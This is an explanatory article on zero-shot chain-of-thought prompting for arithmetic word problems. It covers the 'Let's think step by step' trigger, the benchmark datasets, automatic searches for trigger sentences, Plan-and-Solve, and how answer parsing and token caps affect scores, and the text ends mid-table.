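# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic word problems

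## The method and the problems it was tested on

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its working before it answers a question. The user adds a general sentence such as "Let's think step by step" after the question, lets the model continue, then prompts it again for the final answer. The prompt contains no worked examples. The technique has been tested on arithmetic word problems, which are short stories with numbers in them that end in a question, like those children solve at school. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* and reported that it raised one model's accuracy on a set of these problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

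### What a model does with a prompt

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) point out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that when OpenAI trained GPT-3, a large language model, the "right answer" was whichever token came next in the original text.

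The model starts from a prompt, which is the text the user supplies. It predicts one token, adds it to the end, and predicts the next token from the longer text. Written working can affect the answer that follows it because the model predicts the answer from text that includes the working.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the same zero-shot prompt should give the same output every time. This removes the noise that comes from choosing words at random, but not the noise that comes from the choice of test problems.

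A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, though it may contain an instruction or a fixed template. Either kind can lead a model to write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before its final answer. An answer without such text is a direct answer.

### Where the method came from

Researchers trained models to write out solutions well before anyone tried to get the same effect by adding a sentence to the prompt. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, trained a model to write a justification for an algebra problem before choosing an answer. At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned (further trained) versions of GPT-3 on school math problems with written solutions. A version with 6 billion parameters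 solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write the full solution first, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. Both projects needed thousands of written solutions for training.

Reynolds and McDonell tried to do without the training. They credited GPT-3 users who had posted dialogues online in which a person guided the model through a maths problem one step at a time, and they proposed that a fixed phrase could replace the person. Their phrase was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They showed it on single examples and never measured its effect on accuracy. The one maths example defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)). GPT-3 wrote out some steps and answered 27, but the correct answer is 81. This was the first published demonstration of the idea, and its steps looked tidy despite the wrong answer, which is a reason not to judge the method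 by how its output looks.

They did measure translation from French to English, and used the results to argue that examples in a prompt mostly tell a model which task to do and teach it little about how to do it. On one GPT-3 model, a bare prompt with the names of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. On a smaller model, the ten examples scored slightly higher, 25.1 to 23.5. These results are weak evidence for a general theory of prompting, but they do show that a poor prompt can hide a model's skill.

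Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then tested the idea quantitatively, using worked examples instead of a phrase. They wrote eight short problems with solutions and placed them before each test question. In one of their illustrations, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution in an ordinary few-shot prompt contains only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought solution first explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answers 27 when the example contains only the answer. When the example includes the steps, the model writes out the subtraction and addition and gets 9.

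The method greatly improved the accuracy of large models but not small ones. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school problems built by Cobbe and colleagues. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues found that the smaller models wrote fluent steps that did not make sense. The gains also depended on the difficulty of the problems. PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, where every problem takes more than one operation, but slipped from 93.9% to 91.9% on AddSub, which is mostly simple addition and subtraction.

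Wei and colleagues took a few-shot prompt with bare answers as their baseline, and the other variants they tried also put examples in the prompt. They reported no accuracy for a prompt with no examples, so their results could not settle whether a model needs to see working before it will produce any. Kojima and colleagues filled that gap by taking the examples away and putting one sentence in their place, the same sentence for every kind of problem. The price was a second round. Worked examples also show a model how to phrase its final answer, and without them the researchers had to prompt for the answer separately. (Reynolds and McDonell had already suggested something close to this: stop the model mid-text and insert a fragment that forces a verdict.)

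Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, but most of their results come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

### The six sets of problems

Kojima and colleagues used six sets of arithmetic problems, 4,076 problems in total, and six sets of other kinds, such as common-sense questions. The arithmetic sets range from easy ones such as AddSub to hard ones such as GSM8K. In one AddSub problem, Sandy grows 6 carrots and Sam grows 3, and the solver must find how many they grew together. In one GSM8K problem, James buys a plane for $150,000, rents a hangar for $5,000 a month and spends twice that on fuel, and the solver must find what the plane costs him in the first year. This requires working out the yearly rent ($60,000), doubling it to get the yearly fuel bill ($120,000), and adding both to the price to reach $330,000.

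| Set | Problems | Form of answer | Calculation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 508 | a number | mostly one or two steps |
| AddSub | 395 | a number | addition and subtraction, mostly one step |
| MultiArith | 600 | a number | more than one operation in every problem |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | two to eight steps |
| AQuA-RAT | 254 | one of five options | algebra, usually several steps |
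| SVAMP | 1,000 | a number | one step in about three quarters, two in the rest |

Kojima and colleagues sort these into two easy sets, SingleEq and AddSub, and four that need multi-step reasoning. The split is rough, since at least one SingleEq problem also takes two steps. In it, Benny spends $27 on a $2 drink and five candy bars, and finding the price of a bar takes a subtraction and a division.

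SVAMP is an even poorer fit for the method. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) built it from 100 seed problems that each need a single operation, and they discarded every variation that needed more than two. The 1,000 problems average 1.24 operations each, so about 760 of them take one step. If writing out steps helps mainly on problems with several steps, we should expect a small gain on SVAMP, and that gain is little evidence against the method.

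Patel and colleagues found that solvers trained on the older sets could often answer correctly without seeing the question. On MAWPS, the collection from which SingleEq, AddSub and MultiArith come, the best solver still got 77.7% of problems right with the question deleted. So for SVAMP they wrote variations of problems that require closer reading. Some change the question. For example, if Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3, the original asks how many Jack has now, and the variation asks how many Mary has. Others add an irrelevant number. The result about deleted questions concerns solvers that had trained on similar problems, so it does not carry over directly to a language model working zero-shot, but it is still a reason to interpret high scores on the older sets with caution.

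MultiArith, the source of the headline figure, is a narrow set. Roy and Roth (2016) collected it from a website of school worksheets and called it Commoncore in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*. It has 100 problems of each of six types, such as addition followed by subtraction, or subtraction combined with division. None of the problems contains irrelevant numbers. The set therefore isolates a model's ability to carry out two operations in a row, but results on it are a poor guide to how the model will do on messier problems.

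GSM8K is broader. Cobbe and colleagues paid people to write the problems and tried to avoid near-copies of one template. They judged that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, and estimated that fewer than 2% contain an error serious enough to break them. If that rate holds for the 1,319 test problems, up to 26 may have no sound answer, so differences between scores very near 100% mean little.

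Unlike the other datasets, AQuA-RAT is multiple choice. Ling and colleagues started from questions in the style of the GMAT and GRE, the American entrance exams for graduate study, and paid online workers to write more like them. One problem asks for the ratio of two trains' speeds, given how long each takes to pass a man on a platform and how long they take to pass each other. With five options, random guessing scores about 20%. Wei and colleagues also warn that a model is much more likely to reach the right answer through faulty steps when it chooses from options than when it must produce a number.

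AQuA-RAT is also the smallest of the six sets. Each problem is worth 0.4 percentage points, and an accuracy near 30% has a margin of error of between 5 and 6 points either way, due to chance in which problems are in the set. For GSM8K the margin is about 2.5 points. A gain of 3 points on AQuA-RAT is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

### What a gain could mean

Anyone who runs this method or reads a result from it needs to know what to send to the model in each round, how to extract an answer from the reply, and which direct answer to compare it with. They also need to consider what a properly measured gain shows. The added sentence may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have changed only the form of the output, for instance so that the scoring picks up answers it would otherwise have missed.

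People who favour the first reading sometimes speak of "latent reasoning", and the phrase can mean two quite different things.

One explanation is that the ability is latent: the model can work through a problem but does not do so under its default prompt. Kojima and colleagues make this claim when they write of knowledge "hidden inside LLMs" (large language models). The argument is that the model's parameters are the same with and without the added sentence, and the sentence contains no arithmetic, so whatever solves the problem must already have been in the model. That seems right, but it is harder to say how well hidden the ability was. If the baseline forces the model to produce a number immediately, a gain may show only that the baseline was a bad way to ask. Wei and colleagues make the more modest claim that ordinary prompting sets a lower bound on what a model can do, and they leave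 open whether the network is "reasoning" at all.

The other meaning is silent computation, done inside the network with no intermediate text. Evidence for it has to come from removing that text. Reynolds and McDonell argued that when the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must do all its computation in a single pass through the network, which may not be enough for some problems. The drop that Cobbe and colleagues saw, from 20.6% to 5.2%, is consistent with this.

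Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens would help without written reasoning by replacing the steps in their examples with a row of dots as long as the equation. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.4% on GSM8K with the dots, 6.5% with answers alone and 14.3% with real steps. For that model, at least, the extra tokens helped only when they contained written steps.

A gain from written steps is therefore evidence of latent ability. If anything, it is evidence against silent computation, since a model that could do the whole calculation internally would not need to write it out. If a model instead solves the problem of James's plane at once, with no working, it must have either memorised the answer or done the calculation silently, and the added sentence cannot improve its answer to that problem.

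## The first round: prompting the model to write its working

In the first round, the model writes a chain of thought for the problem. Kojima and colleagues built the prompt from the template "Q: [question]. A: [trigger sentence]". The model continues the text from the end of the trigger sentence. It is prompted for the final answer in the second round.

The trigger sentence, "Let's think step by step", comes after "A:", where the answer begins, so the model is continuing an answer that already opens with those words rather than responding to a request. In the text it trained on, such an opening probably leads to worked steps more often than to a bare number.

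In chat models, the user's message ends before the reply begins, so testers usually put the trigger sentence in the user's message, where it works as an instruction. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), the prompt gives the problem, then "Let's think step-by-step to solve this", then a request for the reasoning followed by the final answer. The tests in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) still use the 2022 sentence, but also ask for the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that a program can easily find. Both designs can get the working and the answer from a single reply. Their results are not strictly comparable with those from 2022, so a write-up should state where the trigger sentence was placed.

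### Settings, and one problem worked through

Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding and capped the output at 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, except for PaLM, where the cap was 256 tokens. For most models they also set "Q:" as a stop sequence, a string that ends the output as soon as the model produces it. Without one, a model that has only learned to continue text will often finish its answer, then invent another question and answer that too. They set no stop sequence for OpenAI's instruction-trained models, including text-davinci-002, which produced the main results.

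In one MultiArith problem, Adam bought 2 boxes of chocolate candy and 5 boxes of caramel candy, with 4 pieces in each box, and the question is how much candy he had in total. After the trigger sentence, text-davinci-002 restated the facts, then multiplied 2 by 4 to get 8 pieces of chocolate and 5 by 4 to get 20 pieces of caramel. It then wrote 8 + 20 = 28 and began a closing sentence, but hit the length cap after "Adam bought 28 pieces of candy in".

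The cut didn't affect the answer here because the model had already written the result, and the second round returned 28. In another published example, the cut came earlier. Megan has 11 pieces of Halloween candy from neighbors and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. With a different trigger sentence, the model added 11 and 5 to get 16, but ran out of tokens before it divided by 8. The second round still gave the correct answer, 2 days, so the model did the last operation without writing it down.

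The token cap is most likely to cut off solutions to problems with many steps, where written working should help most. PaLM's solution to a GSM8K problem about three kinds of pastry runs to about 155 words, which fitted under PaLM's cap of 256 tokens but would not have fitted under the other models' cap of 128. The cap may therefore have lowered text-davinci-002's GSM8K score. Anyone repeating the test should set the cap far higher and count how many outputs reach it.

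### Sixteen trigger sentences

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 trigger sentences on the 600 MultiArith problems with text-davinci-002. They called a sentence instructive if it encouraged reasoning, misleading if it discouraged reasoning or steered it wrong, and irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the task.

| Trigger sentence | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7% |
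| First, | instructive | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3% |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7% |
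| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7% |
| (no trigger sentence) | baseline | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5% |
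| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3% |

The main result is the gap in the middle of the table. Every instructive sentence beat the baseline by at least 28 points, and no other sentence beat it by more than about one, so extra text before the answer is not enough to raise accuracy. The phrase "step by step" is not enough either. The sentence that combines the best trigger with an instruction to give an incorrect answer scores 60 points lower than the trigger alone.

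The most surprising entry is "First,", which contains no instruction yet does nearly as well as the best sentence, presumably because text that opens this way tends to continue with a step.

The model's outputs for Megan's candy suggest why "Let's think" does so much worse. That trigger has no full stop, so the model completed the sentence with "about this in terms of days" and then wrote that Megan would receive candy for 16 days. "First," is also unfinished, but the model completed it with a plan to find the total number of pieces, then calculated 16 pieces and an answer of 2 days. After "Abrakadabra!" the model wrote no working and stated that the candy would last 2.75 days. In the second round it still gave the correct answer, 2, so some of the correct answers in the bottom half of the table are accidents.

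The ranking at the top is much less secure than the gap. The researchers picked the best sentence using the same 600 problems on which they reported its score. The model solved 472 of them with "Let's think step by step" and 464 with "First,". Because both prompts were run on the same problems, the strength of that lead depends on how many problems the model solved with only one of the two. A lead of eight would be hard to attribute to chance only if there were about a dozen such problems or fewer, and there were probably many more, since the two prompts lead the model to write different text.

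This selection hardly matters for the claim that the method works, because even "The answer is after the proof" beat the baseline by a wide margin, and the researchers used the chosen sentence unchanged on the other sets. It does matter for the claim that one wording is the best. A clean test of that claim would pick the sentence on some of the problems and score it on the rest.

The researchers tested the seven misleading and irrelevant sentences in August 2022, and the others in April and May. They used the model through OpenAI's online service, so they could not rule out that it changed in between. A change large enough to explain a gap of this size seems very unlikely.

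### Automatic searches for a better sentence

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better trigger sentences automatically. Two groups soon tried, and a third wrote a longer sentence by hand to fix particular errors.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. A language model proposes many instructions for a task, and the program scores them and keeps the best. To find a trigger sentence, they collected chains of thought that an instruction-trained GPT-3 model had written after "Let's think step by step" and discarded those that led to a wrong answer. They then searched for a sentence beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining chains as probable as possible.

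The search selected "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". This prompt raised accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0%, or about 20 more problems, and on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%, or about 30 more. The search used the same tasks as Kojima and colleagues, so selection may explain some of the gains. The criterion also favors prompts close to the original, because it scores them by how probable they make reasoning chains that the original produced.

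Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, searched directly for trigger sentences that give high accuracy. In their method, OPRO ("optimization by prompting"), one model writes the sentences and another solves problems with them. The first model's prompt contains the 20 best sentences so far with their scores, from worst to best, three sample problems, and a request for a new sentence that scores higher. At each step, the first model writes eight sentences. Each sentence's score is the second model's accuracy on a fixed 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems (about 260). The search runs for up to 200 steps, or 1,600 sentences.

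The search used PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction training, to solve the problems. It started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample, and by step 6 had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. At step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which became well known and scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test set. On the same test set, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and a prompt with no trigger scored 34.0%. A search that used a different model to write the sentences found "Break this down", which scored 79.9%, or about four fewer correct answers out of 1,319 than the "deep breath" sentence.

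The best sentence for one model could be a poor one for another. APE's winning sentence beat "Let's think step by step" on the model that Zhou and colleagues used, but on PaLM 2-L it scored 58.8% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". Small changes in wording also had large effects. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, though most readers would take the second to mean much the same as "Let's think step by step". These differences are too large to be noise on a test set of 1,319 problems, and they suggest that PaLM 2-L was reacting to the exact wording at least as much as to its meaning.

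Yang and colleagues also searched with text-bison, an instruction-trained Google model, and put most of its sentences before the question instead of at the start of the answer. Wording mattered much less with this model. A prompt with no trigger scored 56.8%, "Let's think step by step" scored 64.4%, and the best sentence from four searches scored 68.5%. One search ended with a long paragraph of instructions that scored 62.7%, less than "Let's think step by step".

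Two features of the design make the top scores look better than they are. With only about 260 training problems, a sentence's score has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the highest score among many hundreds of sentences will tend to owe something to luck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training accuracies were often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracies. For each pair of models, they also listed the sentence with the highest test accuracy, the same kind of selection that produced the 2022 winner. The best sentence for PaLM 2-L beat "Let's think step by step" by 8 points, which is too much for selection alone to explain. It also did better on two datasets not used in the search, scoring 95.3% against 85.7% on MultiArith and 54.3% against 44.9% on AQuA-RAT. The 4-point lead on text-bison is much less convincing.

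The search did not carry over reliably to smaller models. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) compares the sentences the search found with "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K. The found sentences scored higher on LLaMa-2-7b (29.8% against 24.3%) and Google's Gemini-Pro (76.9% against 71.3%). They scored lower on Mistral 7B (32.1% against 37.5%) and LLaMa-2-70b (28.0% against 39.4%), and slightly lower on LLaMa-2-13b. The search found the same sentence for LLaMa-2-7b and LLaMa-2-70b, "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with solving a word problem.

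### Plan-and-Solve

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, started by analysing errors rather than searching for a better prompt. They took 100 GSM8K problems that GPT-3 had answered with "Let's think step by step" and found 46 wrong answers. Seven came from calculation errors, 12 from missing steps and 27 from misunderstanding the problem.

To reduce missing steps, "Plan-and-Solve Prompting" replaced the trigger with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, also told the model to extract the relevant variables and their numbers, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense. The paper tested both prompts on text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002, with greedy decoding and the same two rounds.

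| Set | "Let's think step by step" | Plan-and-Solve | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| GSM8K | 56.4% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| AddSub | 85.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| AQuA-RAT | 38.9% | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| SingleEq | 88.1% | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| SVAMP | 69.9% | 72.0% | 75.7% |

The longer wording scored higher on all six sets, which is better evidence than a gain on one, but the pattern of gains does not fit the explanation very well. If planning helps by preventing missed steps, the biggest gain should come on GSM8K, which has the longest solutions. PS+ gained only 2.9 points there, and 6.9 on AddSub, where most problems take one step and need little planning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain on GSM8K was smaller because its language is more complex. That fits their error count, in which misunderstandings made up more than half of the wrong answers, and neither the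 plan nor the reminders about calculation directly address those. The gain on AddSub probably has more to do with the instruction to pick out the numbers.

Another experiment used self-consistency instead of greedy decoding. The model wrote ten chains of thought for each problem, with some randomness, and the most common answer was taken. With the plain 2022 trigger, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.4% to 70.7%, about five times the gain from PS+, but it required ten times as much output. When both prompts used ten samples, PS+ kept a 3-point lead, 73.7% to 70.7%.

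### What these variants do on newer models

Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, measured how much each word in a trigger sentence matters. They replaced each word in the Kojima, APE, OPRO and Plan-and-Solve sentences, among others, with a synonym or a related word, or deleted it, which gave about nine altered sentences per word. They counted how often the model's answer differed from its answer to the original sentence, using 150 problems from each set and four models, including GPT-4o mini.

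In the prompt "Let's think step-by-step", the word "step-by-step" mattered most on arithmetic. On AQuA-RAT, where GPT-4o mini got about 68% of the problems right, changing that word changed 28% of its answers. On GSM8K, where the model got about 92% right, the same edit changed 6%. The better a model already did on a dataset, the less the wording mattered, and this held for the other prompts too.

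These figures overstate the effect of wording on accuracy. They include changes from one wrong option to another, and the researchers ran the models with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed anyway. The researchers did check that the words they called important had effects beyond this noise. In one case, deleting the supposedly important "step-by-step" from the "Take a deep breath" sentence made GPT-4o mini more accurate.

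Plan-and-Solve seems to add nothing on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought by default. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, compared it with ordinary zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. They saw no noticeable difference in accuracy or output length on SVAMP, on a version of GSM8K with less common numbers, or on a harder set of competition-style problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, which could hide a difference of a few points in accuracy but does not affect output length. These models had a cap of about 32,000 tokens, 250 times the one that cut off Adam's solution.

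Changing how the problem was written did shorten the working. Struppek and colleagues had another model rewrite each problem as a short list of facts followed by the question. On SVAMP, this cut output to about a third of its former length, with similar accuracy for all but the smallest model. For models like these, the way the problem is set out appears to matter more than the sentence that starts the chain of thought.

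The 2022 sentence is a sensible default for a new test, and the November 2026 study of spontaneous reasoning used it unchanged. A tester who suspects that wording matters for a particular model can run two or three paraphrases on all the problems and report every score. Searching for a better sentence makes sense mainly for an older model without instruction training, and only if the final score comes from separate problems.

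### How the first round goes wrong

With "Let's think step by step", text-davinci-002 got 128 of the 600 MultiArith problems wrong. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of these answers and sorted them by cause. The largest group, 20 answers, contained logical mistakes too complicated for a simple label. Nine had a single slip, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. Six contained mistakes of common sense or fact. The remaining 15 include several failures that a tester can learn to recognize.

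Five of those 15 contained a needless step. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly worked out that he used 9 tickets and spent 81 dollars on the ride. Then it subtracted 81 from 117, the cost of all the tickets, and answered 36. In another, a restaurant charges 5 dollars per adult and lets children eat free. The model got the right bill of 35 dollars for a group with 8 children, then added 8 to it. PaLM did something similar on a GSM8K problem about chicken feed. It reached the correct 20 cups, started to introduce an unrelated problem on the distributive property, and then answered 12.

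In this failure, the correct result appears in the chain of thought but not in the final answer. A program can search for such cases, though a correct result that is a small number may appear in the chain by coincidence. Only 1 of 42 wrong answers from few-shot chain-of-thought prompting had a needless step. The worked examples stop as soon as they reach the result, so perhaps they also teach the model when to stop, but the counts are too small to be sure.

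Kojima and colleagues put the next three failures under "others", a group of 10 answers. Sometimes the model restates the question and never starts to solve it. In one problem, 12 people are waiting for the bumper cars, 10 leave and 15 join. The model repeated each fact and concluded that 15 people were in line, when the answer is 17. A chain like this contains no calculation and no numbers beyond those in the question, so it is also easy to find automatically.

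Misreading the question is harder to catch. In one problem, Luke earns 9 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars clearing weeds, and the question is how long the money will last if he spends 3 dollars a week. The model wrote a series of its own questions, including how long Luke would take to save 54 dollars, and answered 2 weeks instead of 9. The problem mentions no 54-dollar target, but a person has to read the chain to notice the error.

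The last kind of failure is running out of tokens. In one problem, Wendy sells all but 3 of 9 chocolate bars at 3 dollars each. The model began an algebraic solution, with x as the number of bars sold, and hit the token cap while still setting up the problem. The second round then produced 12 dollars instead of the correct 18. This failure is the easiest to spot, because the chain stops mid-sentence, and the easiest to fix. Under greedy decoding, the model should produce the same text with a higher cap and continue from where it stopped, so the tester needs to rerun only the problems that reached the cap.

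A higher cap does not help when the model is stuck in a loop. On one problem, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, followed the trigger sentence with "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on past Step 25, without filling in any of them. Even PaLM, a far larger model, sometimes responded to the trigger with endless line breaks on problems it had answered correctly without the trigger.

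## The second round: asking for the answer and scoring it

The first round produces a paragraph of working with the result somewhere inside it. The second round gets the model to state that result in a form a program can score. Kojima and colleagues made the second prompt by joining the first prompt, the chain of thought the model had just written, and an answer prompt. The tester has to resend the earlier text because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. For James's plane, the second prompt starts with the question and "Let's think step by step", continues through the model's own sums to the total of $330,000, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continued with "330,000", which is correct.

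Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting can skip this round because each worked example ends with a phrase such as "The answer is 8". The model tends to copy that wording, and a program can search for it. Without examples, the chains for Megan's candy ended differently depending on the trigger sentence. One ended with "16 / 8 = 2", another with a sentence saying the candy would last 2 days, and a third with the number of pieces she would have for Day 2.

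### The answer prompts and the parser

The wording depends on the form of the answer, and the direct answer gets nearly the same prompt as the chain of thought.

| Problems | After a chain of thought | For a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The five numeric sets | Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is | The answer (arabic numerals) is |
| AQuA-RAT | Therefore, among A through E, the answer is | Among A through E, the answer is |

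For AQuA-RAT, the second round also has to turn a result into an option letter. One problem is to find the capacity of a tank measuring 8 m by 6 m by 2.5 m. The chain ended with 120,000 litres without mentioning an option, and the second round returned D, the correct answer.

A short program, the parser, then reads the model's continuation. For numeric answers, it deletes every comma and keeps the first string that looks like a number (an optional minus sign, digits, an optional decimal part). In an example from Kojima and colleagues, it reads "probably 375 and 376" as 375. For AQuA-RAT, it keeps the first capital letter from A to E.

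These rules work well on tidy output but give odd results on untidy output. In one problem, Megan bakes 68 cupcakes, her brother eats 32, and she packs the rest in sixes, which makes 6 packages. GPT-2, a small early model, answered with a list that ran from "6,8,12,16" up to 64. The first number happens to be correct, but the parser deletes commas before extracting numbers, so the list becomes a single 30-digit number. The published number pattern also picks up a full stop after a whole number, so a tester who reuses it should compare answers as numbers, not text. The letter pattern accepts a capital anywhere, so it would extract A from "Answer: D".

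The parser also needs a rule for empty answers. On the cupcake problem, the open 13-billion-parameter model OPT wrote a nonsensical chain of reasoning that happened to end with 6 packages, then returned nothing in the second round.

Taking the first match can mark a response correct even when the model lists several options without choosing one. Kojima and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from a set of common-sense questions where the scored answer was correct, and judged 11 of them faulty. In most of the 11, the model had not settled on one option, and the first it listed was correct. They scored AQuA-RAT with the same rule.

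The few-shot runs used a different rule. The parser took the text after "The answer is" and, if the phrase was missing, searched backwards from the end of the output. The 2022 comparison between zero-shot and few-shot chain-of-thought prompting therefore differs in both prompt and scoring, and the published scores don't show how much the scoring difference affected the results.

### How the second round goes wrong

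In the problem about Wendy's chocolate bars, where the correct answer is $18, the token cap cut off the chain of thought in the middle of a sentence about the cost of the bars she sold. The answer prompt followed that half sentence, and the model wrote that Wendy would have made $12.

The parser read 12 correctly, but 12 appears nowhere in the chain, so there was no result to extract. The model had to solve most of the problem in the answer itself, much as it does when answering directly, and got it wrong. With Megan's candy, it had only one division left and got it right, so a correct answer from the second round doesn't show that the chain reached the result.

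A second round can also hide a token cap that is too low, because it usually returns a number whether or not the chain was finished. A fixed scoring rule makes the problem easier to see. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with different caps and scored the text with a fixed rule. At 128 tokens, the cap Kojima and colleagues used for most models, 99.1% of the outputs were cut off and accuracy was 4.85%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were cut off and accuracy was 93.18%. Raising the cap to 4,096 did not improve accuracy and made the average solution only about 1% longer, because the model stops when it has finished.

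PaLM's answers to the chicken-feed problem went wrong in another way. Each of 20 chickens gets three cups of feed a day. The flock has already had meals of 15 and 25 cups, and the question is how much is left for the last meal. The answer is 60 − 15 − 25 = 20. When asked for a direct answer, PaLM wrote "15 + 25 + 20 = 60".

The first-number rule reads this as 15, and a last-number rule would read 60. The correct answer, 20, is the third term of a correct equation, and a lenient human marker might give credit for it. But the model presented 60 as the result, and the 20 could just as well be the number of chickens, so marking the answer wrong seems fair. The recorded answer of 15 is still misleading, because anyone who studied the model's errors from the parsed answers alone would look for a nonexistent mistake that led to 15.

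With the trigger sentence, the second round turned a correct answer into a wrong one. PaLM had started to introduce an unrelated problem, the answer prompt came straight after it, and the model answered 12. The last number in the chain was 20, so a program that took the last number as the answer would have returned the correct one.

### How the wording of the answer prompt moved scores

Kojima and colleagues ran each arithmetic set once with the answer prompts in the table above and once with a shorter pair: "The answer is" for the direct answer and "Therefore, the answer is" after a chain of thought. The next table shows how many percentage points the shorter wording changed accuracy by.

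| Set | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| AddSub | +4.8 | +5.1 |
| MultiArith | +5.0 | +0.6 |
| GSM8K | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| AQuA-RAT | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| SVAMP | −0.1 | +1.6 |

On MultiArith, the shorter wording raised the direct-answer score from 17.7% to 22.7% (30 more problems) and the chain-of-thought score from 78.7% to 79.3% (about 4 more). The gain from chain of thought therefore fell from 61.0 points to 56.6, which is still large. On SingleEq, an easier set, the same change cut the gain from 3.4 points to zero.

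The wording usually matters less after a chain of thought, probably because the model has normally already written the result and only has to repeat it. It is less clear why the shorter wording helps the direct answer. The model may have seen "The answer is" far more often in training than the version with a parenthesis. The shorter wording is unlikely to help by giving the model room to show some working, because the parser would still take the first number the model wrote.

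The wording of the answer prompt had its largest effect outside arithmetic, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With "The answer (Yes or No) is", direct answers scored 12.7% and chain-of-thought answers 54.8%, a gain of 42 points. With "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% probably means that the parser found no yes or no in most of the replies, and a baseline that far below chance is a good reason to read the raw output.

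### Identical solutions, different scores

Changing the answer prompt also changes what the model writes, so those comparisons mix the model's behavior with the scoring. Two 2026 studies kept the solutions fixed and changed only the method for reading answers from them.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put worked examples from the GSM8K training set, each ending with four hash marks and the answer, before each test problem. They extracted the model's answer in two ways. One used a fixed pattern to find the last place where four hash marks came before a number. The other prompted the model again to return only the final answer as a single number. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, averaged over ten runs. An invalid answer is one that is missing or isn't a single number.

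| Worked examples | Accuracy, fixed pattern | Invalid, fixed pattern | Accuracy, second prompt | Invalid, second prompt |
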